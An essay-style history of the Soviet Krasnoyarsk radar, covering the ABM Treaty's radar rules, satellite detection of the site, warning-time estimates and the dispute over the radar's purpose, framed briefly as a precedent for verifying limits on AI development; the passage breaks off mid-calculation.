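# The Krasnoyarsk radar and the detection of cheating on the ABM Treaty

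## What the ABM Treaty limited and how compliance was checked

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a large radar station that the Soviet Union was building in central Siberia when American satellites found it in 1983. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow a radar for early warning of missile attack at that location. Soviet officials said for six years that the station would track objects in space, but in October 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to demolish it. Because the Soviet government eventually confirmed the charge, we can check which parts of the American judgement rested on good evidence from outside. Governments that wanted to limit AI development by agreement would need to know the same about their judgement of a covert AI project, and they could compare it with the Krasnoyarsk case.

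### Why the two sides limited defences

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It committed the United States and the Soviet Union to remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that if one side built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles and put several warheads on each so that enough would still get through. The first side would then want more interceptors, and the arms race would continue. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling members of Congress that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems".

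Both governments also had practical reasons to accept limits, since each had reason to doubt it could get the defence it was giving up. According to Burr, Nixon and Kissinger began in 1969 with plans for a twelve-site American system called Safeguard, which they also valued as a bargaining chip, but the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate to save its funding. CIA analysts noted in 1970 that the Soviet Union had cut back Moscow's missile defences, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm them.

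Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each side from deploying ABM systems to defend its whole territory and from acting to "provide a base for such a defense". As an exception, Article III allowed each side two deployment areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its area around Moscow, and the United States kept its area around a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Congress soon shut down the ABM site.

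A hundred interceptors are no threat to an arsenal of thousands of warheads, but they could become one if a country had prepared everything needed to add several thousand more quickly. Arms controllers call this danger breakout, the rapid completion of a forbidden capability from parts prepared in advance. Article I addressed it by banning a "base" for a nationwide system. The Department of State (1972), in the letter that submitted the treaty to Nixon, explained that this ban covered radars, "even ABM-capable radars deployed for other purposes", if they could support such a system.

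### Why radars as well as interceptors

An interceptor can't hit a warhead without data on where the warhead is and where it will be seconds later. In 1972 only radar could provide that data, and the most suitable type was the large phased-array radar (LPAR), a fixed installation that steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once. LPARs are harder to hide than interceptors, which a state can build in a factory and store indoors. An LPAR takes years to build and must stand in the open with a clear view of the sky, and the big ones are as tall as an apartment tower.

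American officials saw early on that radars were the best part of an ABM system to limit. In *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, a secret Department of Defense paper of October 1971, the representative of the Secretary of Defense's office called radar infrastructure "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion, clandestine or legal, of ABM systems". In *National Security Decision Directive 313*, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Ronald Reagan likewise told his delegates to the 1988 treaty review that the negotiators had recognised large phased-array radars (LPARs) as the "long-lead time elements" of a territorial defence. If the part that takes longest to build is also the easiest to see, the other side is warned years before the defence works.

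The 1971 paper gives a second motive for limiting radars. Radars are fragile, and a defence that depends on a few of them fails when they fail. The State Department's representative was not worried about a third Soviet radar complex near Moscow because the complexes' coverage overlapped little, so an attacker would need to destroy only one of the three to open up the corresponding sector. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted any compromise to preserve "the vulnerability of the Moscow system". This argument led to the limit in Article III of six radar complexes around a capital, each at most three kilometres across, which keeps the number of targets small.

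But the two sides could not ban large radars altogether, because both needed them to warn of an attack and to track satellites. Washington's opening position was still very strict. According to the Department of Defense paper, the American draft of July 1971 would have frozen Soviet early-warning radars at those already operating or under construction. It would also have required mutual agreement before either side deployed any other new phased-array radar above a certain power, apart from a limited number of ABM radars in the permitted areas. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972), two of Kissinger's staff, reported in the memorandum *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February* that the Soviet delegation was resisting any constraint on these other radars. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also disliked the requirement for mutual agreement, because it would have bound the United States as well.

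By May 1972 the negotiators had replaced the veto with a rule about where early-warning radars could be built and a list of permitted purposes for other large radars. The legality of the Krasnoyarsk station therefore depended on whether it was for early warning or space tracking, and the argument over that lasted six years. It could hardly have lasted so long under the July 1971 draft, which would have banned new Soviet early-warning radars anywhere and required American consent for a new space-tracking radar of that size.

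### The periphery rule

Article VI(b), which the Soviet Union eventually admitted breaking, required each side to put any new early-warning radar only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Older radars could stay where they were.

The Department of State explained that the rule would minimise the chance that a warning radar could contribute to "an effective ABM defense of points in the interior". A radar on a country's northern coast, facing north over the sea, can detect warheads as they come over the horizon and give warning. Once the warheads pass overhead, they are behind the antenna and it can no longer track them, although this is when an interceptor near the target would need guidance. A radar facing the same way but a thousand kilometres inland could follow warheads across a thousand kilometres of the country's own territory. This would make it far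 more useful for battle management, the precise tracking that directs interceptors at warheads.

A warhead covers roughly seven kilometres a second, so putting a radar a thousand kilometres inland instead of at the edge of the country shortens the warning by almost two and a half minutes, if the radar's range is the same. A state that cared only about warning would therefore want to build at the edge even without the treaty, at least if building there were no harder than building inland.

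The rule also left warning radars exposed to attack. An attacker reaches a border radar first and can disable it with one warhead or an air strike, so a general planning a nationwide defence would not want to depend on one. An inland radar is easier to protect and can sit behind the defences it serves. American negotiators had worried about the combination of radars and nearby defences well before they had a treaty. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which accompany the treaty, include an American declaration of July 1970 about Hen House, the NATO name for the Soviet warning radars of the time. In it, the United States said that these radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances, and that it would regard any increase in the anti-aircraft missiles around them as inconsistent with an agreement.

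The treaty does not define how far inland the "periphery" extends, so there could have been a real dispute over a radar fifty kilometres inland, but hardly over one in the middle of Siberia. It is also unclear when a radar counts as deployed. Article II expressly covers ABM components still under construction, but Article VI(b) uses only the verb "deploy", and a half-finished early-warning radar is arguably not yet deployed.

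### The three-million limit

A rule for early-warning radars alone would have been simple to evade: build the same thing and call it something else. The Department of State observed that a sufficiently powerful phased-array radar has an inherent capacity for ABM use even if its owner put it up for air defence or air traffic control. Agreed Statement F, one of the *Agreed Statements* that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signature, therefore limits all phased-array radars by size. The measure is what the negotiators called a radar's potential:

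potential = mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

A radar's power determines how much energy it sends out. Its antenna area determines how tightly it can focus the beam and how much of the faint echo it can collect. The product of the two, called the radar's potential, roughly indicates how much sky it can search and how far out. Neither side may deploy a phased-array radar with a potential above three million, except for the permitted uses.

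The American draft of 1971 had set the threshold at one million. The final threshold of three million matches the strength that Agreed Statement B assigns to the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of the two large radars that the United States was building for missile defence at Grand Forks.

The arithmetic for Krasnoyarsk is short. The station had separate antennas for sending and receiving, and the smaller one, the transmitter, measured about 30 by 40 metres:

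30 m × 40 m = 1,200 m²

3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 m² = 2,500 W

An antenna of that area reaches the limit at a mean power of 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle draws. For the receiver, which is about 80 metres square, the figure is below 500 watts. A radar meant to see missiles thousands of kilometres away emits far more than either. Photographs show an antenna's area long before the radar is switched on, but the power of an unfinished radar has to be estimated. Here a rough estimate was enough, because a radar of this class was clearly over the limit, and the two governments could dispute only its location and purpose.

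The permitted uses are these:

| Use of a phased-array radar with a potential above three million | Where it may stand |
|---|---|
| Missile defence (Article III) | Inside a permitted deployment area |
| Testing of missile defences (Article IV) | At an agreed test range |
| Early warning, if new (Article VI(b)) | On the periphery, facing outward |
| Tracking objects in outer space (Statement F) | No restriction |
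| National technical means of verification (Statement F) | No restriction |

An outsider with a map can do much of the checking for the uses in the upper three rows, but the lower two depend on what the radar is for. Statement F sets no technical test for a space-tracking radar and does not require the builder to announce or explain one. Soviet officials later relied on this space-tracking exception. The two sides did know how to close such a gap. Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, recorded an understanding about instrumentation radars, which measure the performance of weapons in trials. Phased-array instrumentation radars with a potential above three million could stand only at the ABM test ranges. Statement F does not limit where space-tracking radars can be built.

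### Watching from outside

Each government was to verify the other's compliance with these limits without entering its territory. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, an account published by Atomic Archive, describes intensive research into how this could be done. The research led to Article XII, under which each side uses its own national technical means (NTM), a diplomatic term for ways of watching another state from outside, such as photographic satellites and the interception of signals.

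Neither side may interfere with the other's NTM; the Department of State gave the example of tampering with a satellite in orbit. Nor may either side use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. This second duty is limited, because the same paragraph says that neither side has to change its current practices of construction or assembly. A state that had always put a roof over a certain kind of work could go on doing so, and the roof would be a violation only if its purpose was to hide something.

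There were no on-site inspections, and neither government had to give notice of a new radar or hand over its specifications. An inspector in the building might have looked at the electronics or asked an engineer what the antenna was for. In 1972, each government could learn such things only by spying, by inference, or from what the other chose to disclose.

Negotiators could accept this because they had mostly limited things that satellites can count. Article V bans mobile land-based systems, which would have been hard to track. American officials also considered what cheating might go undetected. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt discussed a Pentagon proposal to let each side defend missile silos with a thousand or more short-range interceptors, and warned that the Soviet Union could cheat undetectably to extend such a defence to about 12 percent of its population. The CIA doubted that anyone could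 verify the scheme. The treaty left it out, though there were also political objections to it.

For some limits, then, observation was nearly enough. A count of 130 launchers around a capital, for example, would show a violation. Large radars also had to be identified. Detection means learning that an object or activity exists, while identification means establishing what it is for, and so whether the treaty forbids it. An LPAR's size and immobility made it about as easy to detect as any military object could be, but the same concrete block could hold a legal radar or an illegal one.

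The Reagan administration conceded much of this in its 1988 instructions, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. It warned that comparing radars by the physical features visible to NTM "will provide only ambiguous conclusions" about which are ABM radars and which are for early warning. This warning should be discounted a little, since the administration was using it to reject a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their measurements. Still, it came from a government that was then accusing the Soviet Union of a clear violation. The administration's remedy was to judge a radar's role in light of the other systems around it, which depends more on inference and argument than on sharper photographs.

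### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII provided for a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to take up questions that photographs could not settle. The two governments set up this private US-Soviet body by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. Its first task was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The Department of State foresaw a procedure in which one side would raise a question based on what its NTM had shown, and the other could supply information to clear it up. Under the treaty, supplying this information was voluntary, and each side decided for itself what was necessary.

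The treaty treats a radar of a type "tested in an ABM mode" as an ABM radar, which gives observers some behaviour to look for. In 1978 the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) agreed that the phrase should not apply to early-warning radars or to radars that track objects in space. The exemption was sensible, since a warning radar can hardly do its job without tracking missiles in flight. But it made large radars harder to classify, because observing such a radar at work would not by itself be enough to count it as an ABM radar under the treaty.

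The Standing Consultative Commission's meetings were confidential. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reports that a spokesman for the American arms control agency would not discuss an exchange there. Privacy lets a government correct a mistake without a public defeat, and the early record looks good. According to the official narrative printed with the treaty, in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity had stopped or further information had removed the concern. That is an American government's account of its own diplomacy, and it fits the 1970s much better than the 1980s.

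The commission had no neutral member and no power to rule, so it could not settle a dispute between the two delegations about what a radar was for. Either government could withdraw from the treaty under Article XV on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. An LPAR takes far longer than six months to build, so a side that found a forbidden radar early in its construction, and was sure enough to act, would have time to respond before the radar gave its builder an advantage. This is what specialists mean by timely detection.

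## Finding the radar, and whether it was found in time

American photo interpreters identified the radar in July 1983, in forest about 760 kilometres north of the nearest border. They called it Abalakovo, after a nearby town. Russian sources call the site Yeniseysk, and Western newspapers called it Krasnoyarsk, after the capital of the region. The fullest account of the find is *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed satellite pictures for the American intelligence agencies.

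In the first picture, the frame of the transmitter building was complete, and builders had stacked antenna modules about three quarters of the way up its face. Cloud hid the receiver, 840 metres away. A later picture showed about 90 percent of the receiver's frame standing. The receiver building was 95 metres long and would probably rise to 86 metres.

The interpreters recognised the design because they already knew of four Soviet radars of the same type, and they used two of these to estimate when construction had begun. The Krasnoyarsk transmitter looked like the one at Pechora, in the far north of European Russia, after two and a half years of construction, and like the one at Sary-Shagan, in Kazakhstan, after about two years. The interpreters concluded that work had been going on for two to two and a half years before they noticed it, which puts the start in the first half of 1981. The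 receiver was less advanced. The receivers at the other two sites had reached the same stage after 12 to 21 months, so either the Krasnoyarsk receiver was started later than the transmitter or work on it was going slowly. The estimated start date could easily be off by several months.

The Soviet government had approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan for a whole network, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). For about a year and a half after that, there was probably little or nothing at the site for a satellite to photograph.

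### Watching a known site and searching for an unknown one

Once analysts knew where a site was, they could follow it closely. The CIA's 1983 survey *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities* gives many examples. At one launch site near Moscow, analysts saw no interceptor silos in October 1980 but found some in late February 1981. At a second site, they identified four silos in January 1983 and judged that work on them had probably begun in late 1982. They counted 96 launchers against the treaty's limit of 100. They also worked out that Soviet crews would have to remove some old launchers before digging at another site, where the only signs of construction so far were a new fence and some buildings.

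The delays there were a few months at most, as they were at Krasnoyarsk after July 1983. By January 1984 the National Photographic Interpretation Center had about half a dozen sets of pictures and could report that workers had fixed a horizontal beam across the top of the transmitter's antenna and were putting a roof on the receiver.

Finding the site was much harder. The Soviet Union covered about 22 million square kilometres, and the radar's two main buildings stood less than one kilometre apart. Sharper cameras would not have helped much. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, reported in March 1985 that the best satellites could make out objects ten centimetres across, but a camera that sharp photographs only a small area at a time. Finding a site requires wide coverage, clear skies and someone to look through all the film.

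The newspaper attributed the late discovery to cloud and "the long Arctic night over Siberia". Cloud is plausible, since it hid half the site in the first picture. The Arctic night is a weaker explanation, because the radar stood at about 58 degrees north, the latitude of northern Scotland and well south of the Arctic Circle. Midwinter days there are short and the sun is low, but the summers of 1981 and 1982 had plenty of daylight.

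A shortage of search satellites may explain more. For wide searches the United States relied on HEXAGON, a series of satellites that photographed strips up to 670 kilometres wide and dropped the film back to earth in capsules. The *Historical Summary of the HEXAGON Program* (1986), by the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran American spy satellites, lists every launch and the length of each mission. One mission ended in early March 1981, at about the time construction of the radar probably began. The next lasted from May to the start of December 1982, and the one after that began on 20 June 1983. HEXAGON was in orbit for less than seven of the 27 months before that June launch.

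The agency had partial substitutes. According to an article in The Space Review, an online magazine on space history and policy, it took an older satellite, modified for wide searches, out of storage and launched it in January 1982. The newer KH-11 satellites sent their pictures down electronically but could not match HEXAGON's coverage.

The HEXAGON satellite launched in June 1983 may have found the radar, but only if its first film capsule came down early. Otherwise, another satellite took the picture. The HEXAGON mission lasted 270 days and carried four main film capsules, so at even intervals the first would have landed in late August. Another article in The Space Review explains that managers had lengthened the intervals between capsules because they valued coverage above speed. But *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper dated 5 August 1983 from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think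 tank, already cites a newspaper column about the radar from 27 July. The paper attributes the discovery to a "routine sweep" of the eastern Soviet Union, which fits both possibilities and suggests that nobody had tipped off the searchers.

The 1982 mission may well have photographed the site. Its cloud-free pictures covered about four times the area of the Soviet Union, although they included other countries and repeated views of the same places. But a large radar does not look like one in its first year or two of construction. At Pushkino, just north of Moscow, analysts saw cleared ground by May 1978 but could not tell what the building was for until July 1980. An interpreter who came across foundations in the Siberian forest in 1982 would have had much less reason to look closely.

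Expectations may have played a part too. In August 1987 William Staples of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency circulated draft answers to Senator Jesse Helms's questions to the president. In the draft, *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions* (Staples, 1987), officials guessed from a gap in radar coverage that the next Soviet station might go up near Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. If analysts reasoned this way before 1983, they would have looked on the Arctic or Pacific coast, where the treaty allowed a radar covering the north-east.

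### The commercial photograph of 1987

For almost four years, outsiders had to take the American description of the site largely on trust. Then in April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a satellite photograph of the site, issued by the Swedish company Space Media Network. A news item in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) said the picture appeared to confirm the American charge of a treaty violation.

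The item does not name the satellite. The best-known civilian one of the time was the French SPOT, launched in February 1986. According to *Peacekeeping satellites*, it could distinguish objects ten metres apart, enough to make out a bridge or a jumbo jet but not a car. At that resolution the Krasnoyarsk receiver would appear as a block about ten dots long. An outsider could check that two very large buildings stood there and measure how far they were from the border. That distance was central to the American case, but Soviet officials weren't denying it. Such a picture could not settle the radar's purpose, so "confirm" was too strong a word.

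The company also knew where to look, because the American government had made the location public. Civilian satellites could therefore check an accusation, even though they could not search a continent for violations. Zimmerman (1990), in *Remote sensing satellites, superpower relations and public diplomacy*, notes that the superpowers had begun to use civilian satellite pictures in public arguments about arms control. These pictures let a government support its charge without showing how good its own satellites are.

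### How much warning the discovery gave

Whether the discovery was timely depends on a simple subtraction:

warning time = construction time − time under construction before discovery

The discovery is timely if the warning time is longer than the time needed to respond. The main dates for Krasnoyarsk are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1979 | Soviet government approves the radar |
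| First half of 1981 | Construction probably begins |
| July 1983 | American interpreters identify it |
| 1986 | Earliest date the interpreters expect the outside to be finished |
| 1987 or 1988 | American forecasts of first operation |
| 1987 | Soviet government halts construction, with the radar unfinished |

The Los Angeles Times predicted that the radar would start operating in 1987, and the secret American report that Gertz described gave 1988. If these forecasts were right, the United States had at least three and a half years of warning, and perhaps more than five. Such forecasts are less certain than estimates of when the walls will be up, because the last stage of the work is mostly electronics and happens indoors.

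Helms had asked how much warning the United States would have of a Soviet nationwide defence. In their draft answers, officials estimated that a new ABM radar would take at least three to five years to build and bring into operation, and a launch complex two to five. Those are construction times, and the warning would be shorter. If satellites missed the first two to two and a half years of work, as they did at Krasnoyarsk, the United States would have between six months and three years' warning of a new radar. The treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, so at the short end of that range the United States could have found the radar, given notice the same day and left the treaty just as the radar began operating.

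In practice Soviet builders were far slower than this. The Pechora transmitter reached the Krasnoyarsk transmitter's stage of construction in March 1977, and according to Podvig the radar there went into service in 1984, five years behind schedule. At the same pace Krasnoyarsk would have started work in about 1991. Pechora was one of the first of its kind, so it may have taken longer than later radars would, but the Sary-Shagan radar, begun around 1980, was still unfinished at the end of the decade. American officials probably had more time than they thought. By September 1987 the Pentagon itself was allowing for a longer timeline. *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted its view that the whole warning network could be operating by the mid-1990s.

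### Does the case vindicate satellites?

There is a good argument that it does:

1. A radar that could support a nationwide defence is too large to hide.
2. It has to stand in the open for years before it works.
3. A state that keeps photographing the other's territory will therefore find it before it works.
4. The time that remains is enough to respond.
5. So neither side can gain a military advantage by building such a radar in secret.

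The claim about size is the most secure, since a camouflage net can't disguise an 86-metre building for long. But Krasnoyarsk wasn't much of a test, because the interpreters' report mentions no attempt at concealment, and the builders mounted the antenna modules in full view while the walls and roof were still incomplete. A government that wanted to hide the work could at least have closed the building first and made the early stages harder to recognise.

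The radar stood in view for years, and interpreters found it before it worked. How much this proves depends on how regularly the United States was searching. If HEXAGON had been overhead throughout 1981 and 1982, interpreters might have found the site a year earlier. If the June 1983 launch had failed and no other satellite had passed over on a clear day, they might have found it a year later. By the American forecasts, that would still have been soon enough. It would have been too late if the builders had needed only three or four years, so the success was partly due to slow Soviet construction.

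Critics can object that almost four years passed between the decision to build the radar and its discovery. The Los Angeles Times took this side in 1985, writing that the radar showed the "excruciating difficulties" of verifying arms control. But the four-year figure slightly overstates how long the satellites missed it. For the first sixteen to twenty-two months they could have photographed little or nothing, and only a spy or an intercepted message could have revealed the plan. The search did fail for the remaining two years or more.

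The reply is that this failure did the United States no harm. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and had no wish to excuse Moscow, said in 1985 that American security had "not yet suffered" from any of the Soviet violations. The radar was still unfinished in September 1987, when the Los Angeles Times reported in *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* that visiting Americans thought the construction shoddy. It never went into service. Even a working radar would not have been a defence by itself. According to the draft answers to Helms, a nationwide system would need extensive further construction, and the chance of such a deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s was roughly 10 percent.

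I find this reply convincing about what happened, and a bit less so about what would have happened had the work gone on.

The Pentagon worried that a finished set of radars would let the Soviet Union deploy a national defence quickly. Radars took longest to build, so once each one came into service, the United States would have had only the two to five years needed to build a launch complex, minus the time it took to spot the complex by satellite. Analysts would have found launch complexes near Moscow within months because they were already watching there, but in other parts of the country they would have had to search again.

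Whether there was enough time to respond also depends on what the response would be. By March 1985, twenty months after the discovery, the Pentagon had not decided to ask for money for decoys or manoeuvring warheads, the obvious ways to get past a Soviet defence. Officials may have thought the danger was small or distant, in which case they had ample warning. Critics of the administration saw a failure to act on a violation it had announced. Either way, satellite detection had left several years to respond, and US officials spent much of that time arguing with Moscow, and to some extent with each other, about what the radar was for.

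## Space tracking, early warning or missile defence: establishing the radar's purpose

Soviet officials maintained the station would track objects in space. Most American analysts believed it would warn of missile attack, and some officials, especially in the Pentagon, suspected it would help shoot missiles down. Agreed Statement F allowed only one of these uses at that site, space tracking. An early-warning radar there would have violated the treaty but would not by itself have threatened anyone.

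American analysts could choose between the explanations by comparing the station with Soviet radars of known purpose, and then judging how well its location and orientation suited space tracking, early warning and missile defence.

### The design

The transmitter and the receiver each had a single flat antenna facing 40 degrees east of north. The radar was to work at a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres, which corresponds to a frequency of 150 to 200 megahertz, close to those of broadcast television.

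Analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center compared the Krasnoyarsk radar's measurements with those of earlier radars of the type. The receiver building was the same height and length as the ones at Pechora, Sary-Shagan and Lyaki, in Azerbaijan. The transmitter building was only 37 metres high, compared with 56 at Pechora. The one at Sary-Shagan was just as low, however, so the difference did not point to a new kind of radar. The comparison mattered because Moscow had acknowledged that Pechora was for early warning. A statement in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987) cites the CIA for that acknowledgement and for the judgement that the Krasnoyarsk and Pechora radars were identical.

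A family likeness could still mislead. The older Hen House radars came in two versions, and American analysts believed that one warned of missiles while the other mainly tracked satellites. Soviet engineers had therefore already adapted one design to both jobs, which is more or less what Moscow now claimed to be doing again. The interpreters told the versions apart by how far the antennas leaned back from the vertical:

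| Soviet radar | Tilt of the antennas | Job, in the American assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk, Pechora, Lyaki, Sary-Shagan | 20° | Early warning |
| Hen House, first version | 20° | Early warning |
| Hen House, second version | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° together | Satellite tracking |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | 25° | Battle management |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | 30°, on four faces | Guiding interceptors |

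A Hen House antenna tilted at 20 degrees could follow a warhead from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. That suits early warning, since a distant warhead first appears at the horizon. Satellites cross the whole sky, and the Hen Houses that tracked them needed antennas at four tilts, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, to cover it. The 20-degree tilt at Krasnoyarsk therefore does not rule out satellite tracking, but the absence of the other three tilts is better evidence against it.

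The tilt is weaker evidence against a missile defence purpose. The two battle-management radars near Moscow lean at 25 degrees, just five degrees different from Krasnoyarsk, and they also have separate transmitters and receivers, as Krasnoyarsk did. Only the Pushkino radar looks plainly different, because it has four faces and can cover every direction.

### Where it pointed

Published accounts give very different distances from the radar to the border because they measure to different borders. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 760 kilometres south of the radar, behind its antennas. Gelb (1985), in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, put this distance at about 500 miles (800 kilometres), and Kaplan (1985), in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, put it at about 600 miles, which is too high.

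The border that the radar faced was much farther away. From the site's coordinates in a CIA list of Soviet installations, a line drawn at 40 degrees east of north runs about 4,600 kilometres, nearly all over Soviet land, before it reaches the sea by the Bering Strait. The "almost 3,000 miles" in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* refers to this distance. Krasnoyarsk therefore met neither condition of the periphery rule.

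The direction made sense for early warning. According to *The Soviets and SDI* (November 1986), the Soviet Union had eleven older warning radars around its edge and was building nine new large ones. Most of the new radars duplicated or improved existing coverage, but Krasnoyarsk closed the last gap. American intelligence officials told Kaplan that this gap lay towards the northern Pacific, where the US Navy had recently begun to send its Trident missile submarines. In an internal note, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) also connected the antenna's direction with a missile threat from the north-east.

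It is less obvious that a radar so far inland could see anything over that ocean. Radar waves at these wavelengths travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides whatever is low and far away. If we ignore refraction, the lowest line of sight leaves the radar level with the ground. The radar, the centre of the earth and the object then form a right-angled triangle, and the lowest height at which the radar can see the object is

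height = R × (1/cos(d/R) − 1)

where d is the distance along the ground, R is the earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres, and d/R is an angle in radians.

| Distance along the ground | Lowest visible height |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | about 80 km |
| 2,000 km | about 330 km |
| 3,000 km | about 780 km |
| 4,000 km | about 1,500 km |

Suppose an American submarine south of the Aleutian Islands fires a missile at a target near the radar, 6,000 kilometres away, along the path that takes the least energy. Ignoring the powered climb and the earth's rotation, the flight lasts about 23 minutes and peaks at 1,100 kilometres. The warhead crosses the Soviet coast north of Kamchatka, about 4,000 kilometres from the radar. The radar can't see it there, because at that distance it would have to be 1,500 kilometres up to be visible. It rises above the radar's horizon at a ground distance of about 3,450 kilometres,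 a little under 14 minutes before impact. A radar on the coast would have detected it soon after launch, about 22 minutes before impact.

On these assumptions, the inland site reduces the warning time by roughly eight minutes. Senior American officials gave Gelb a smaller figure, about 6 minutes out of 22 for a missile launched from a submarine. The reduction depends on the missile's path and on where along the coast the alternative radar would have stood. Either way, Moscow would have had about a quarter of an hour of warning from a direction its radars had not previously covered.

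The officials thought this loss so large that early warning could not be the real purpose. CIA analysts disagreed. In a secret memorandum of June 1986, *The Krasnoyarsk Radar*, they judged that the radar's main mission was to detect and track ballistic missiles (Smith reprints the summary in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*). They accepted that the inland site gave up some warning time, but calculated that the radar could still track warheads for about as long as the other Soviet warning radars did. In their view, Soviet planners had accepted less warning time to get a better forecast of where each warhead would land. An inland radar watches a later part of the flight, so it has less of the path to extrapolate.

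### Whether it could track satellites

The horizon also limits how well the station could have tracked satellites, the job Moscow claimed for it. A satellite 300 kilometres up is visible only within about 1,900 kilometres of the radar. Even on the generous assumption that the antennas could steer their beams 60 degrees to either side, the southernmost point they could watch at that height would lie at about 51 degrees north. A satellite whose orbit is tilted less than 51 degrees to the equator never gets that far north, so the radar would never detect it. The same antennas facing south would have reached down to about 41 degrees north, and a site in the Soviet south would have reached farther still.

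The radar's north-easterly direction was of some use for tracking satellites. Those in near-polar orbits, including many of the American photographic ones, pass over the Arctic on every circuit, and the radar would have detected a fair number of those passes. Gelb reported that Britain had asked the United States for its intelligence on the radar and had sent back a preliminary report in January 1985, which called the Soviet explanation of space tracking "plausible" and battle management "unlikely". Some American analysts agreed that space tracking could not be ruled out. They noted that Pave Paws, an American early-warning radar, also tracks objects in space, and that the site and direction might suit the orbits the Soviet Union planned for its own satellites. Even so, Gelb's British and American sources thought early warning was the most likely purpose.

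Critics of the Soviet claim also cited the radar's wavelength, though this is weaker evidence than its direction and missing tilts. Jim Moody, a Democratic congressman who visited the site in 1987, wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *A visit to Krasnoyarsk* that the radar had the wrong frequency for space tracking as well as a poor direction. Objects much smaller than the wavelength return a very faint echo, so a radar working at 1.5 to 2 metres would have trouble detecting small satellites and debris. But the Hen House radars, which tracked satellites, also worked at metre wavelengths, and Soviet engineers evidently found them good enough.

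American officials did not always use their strongest arguments. Gertz (1986) quotes a secret report in which they said that continued construction and the lack of any credible alternative had strengthened their view of the radar's purpose. Continued construction does not support that view, because a government would keep building a legal radar as well as an illegal one.

The station could have tracked satellites, as every large warning radar must, if only to avoid mistaking them for warheads. But Moscow could not explain why anyone would pay for an enormous space-tracking radar that had a second-rate view of space and covered the one gap in the country's missile warning.

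### Early warning or battle management

Kenneth Adelman told Gelb that top officials in the Reagan administration's different departments were "unanimous" that the radar was illegal, and that experts disagreed only about whether it was also meant for battle management.

The case for battle management began with the territorial defence that such a radar might make possible. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that large phased-array radars were the foundation of any such defence, a view Gordon (1986) reports alongside the CIA's in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. The inland site fitted this view, since the radar looked out across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Some in Washington went further, and a secret report that Gertz described in 1985 ruled out early warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* stated as fact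 in 1985 that the radar would be able to direct interceptors over much of Soviet Asia.

CIA officials had drafted a more sceptical assessment in 1984, *Implications of a New Soviet Phased-Array Radar*. It was secret, but reporters learned its main points, and Kaplan summarised three of them: the radar pointed the wrong way to track incoming American intercontinental missiles, its frequency made it vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions, and it had one face, while other Soviet ABM radars had four.

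The argument about direction is right for most of the country. Missiles flying from the American Midwest to Moscow or the Urals would have passed well to the west of the radar's view. The argument is weaker for central Siberia. The shortest path from the missile fields of North Dakota and Montana to the radar itself arrives from about 10 to 17 degrees east of north. That is within 30 degrees of the direction the antennas faced, and a phased array can normally steer its beam that far. The radar could therefore have observed an attack on its own region, which had missile bases worth defending.

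The radar's low frequency is a more serious handicap. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air, and these electrons absorb and bend radio waves, an effect called blackout. The absorption falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a radar with a tenth of the wavelength would suffer about a hundredth as much. An early-warning radar can tolerate blackout because it has done most of its work by the time the first warhead explodes. A battle-management radar has to keep working through the explosions, including those of its own side's interceptors, many of which carried nuclear warheads.

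The long wavelength also makes for a broad beam. In radians, a beam is about as wide as the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 1.75 metres and a receiving antenna 80 metres across, that is

1.75 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.022 radians

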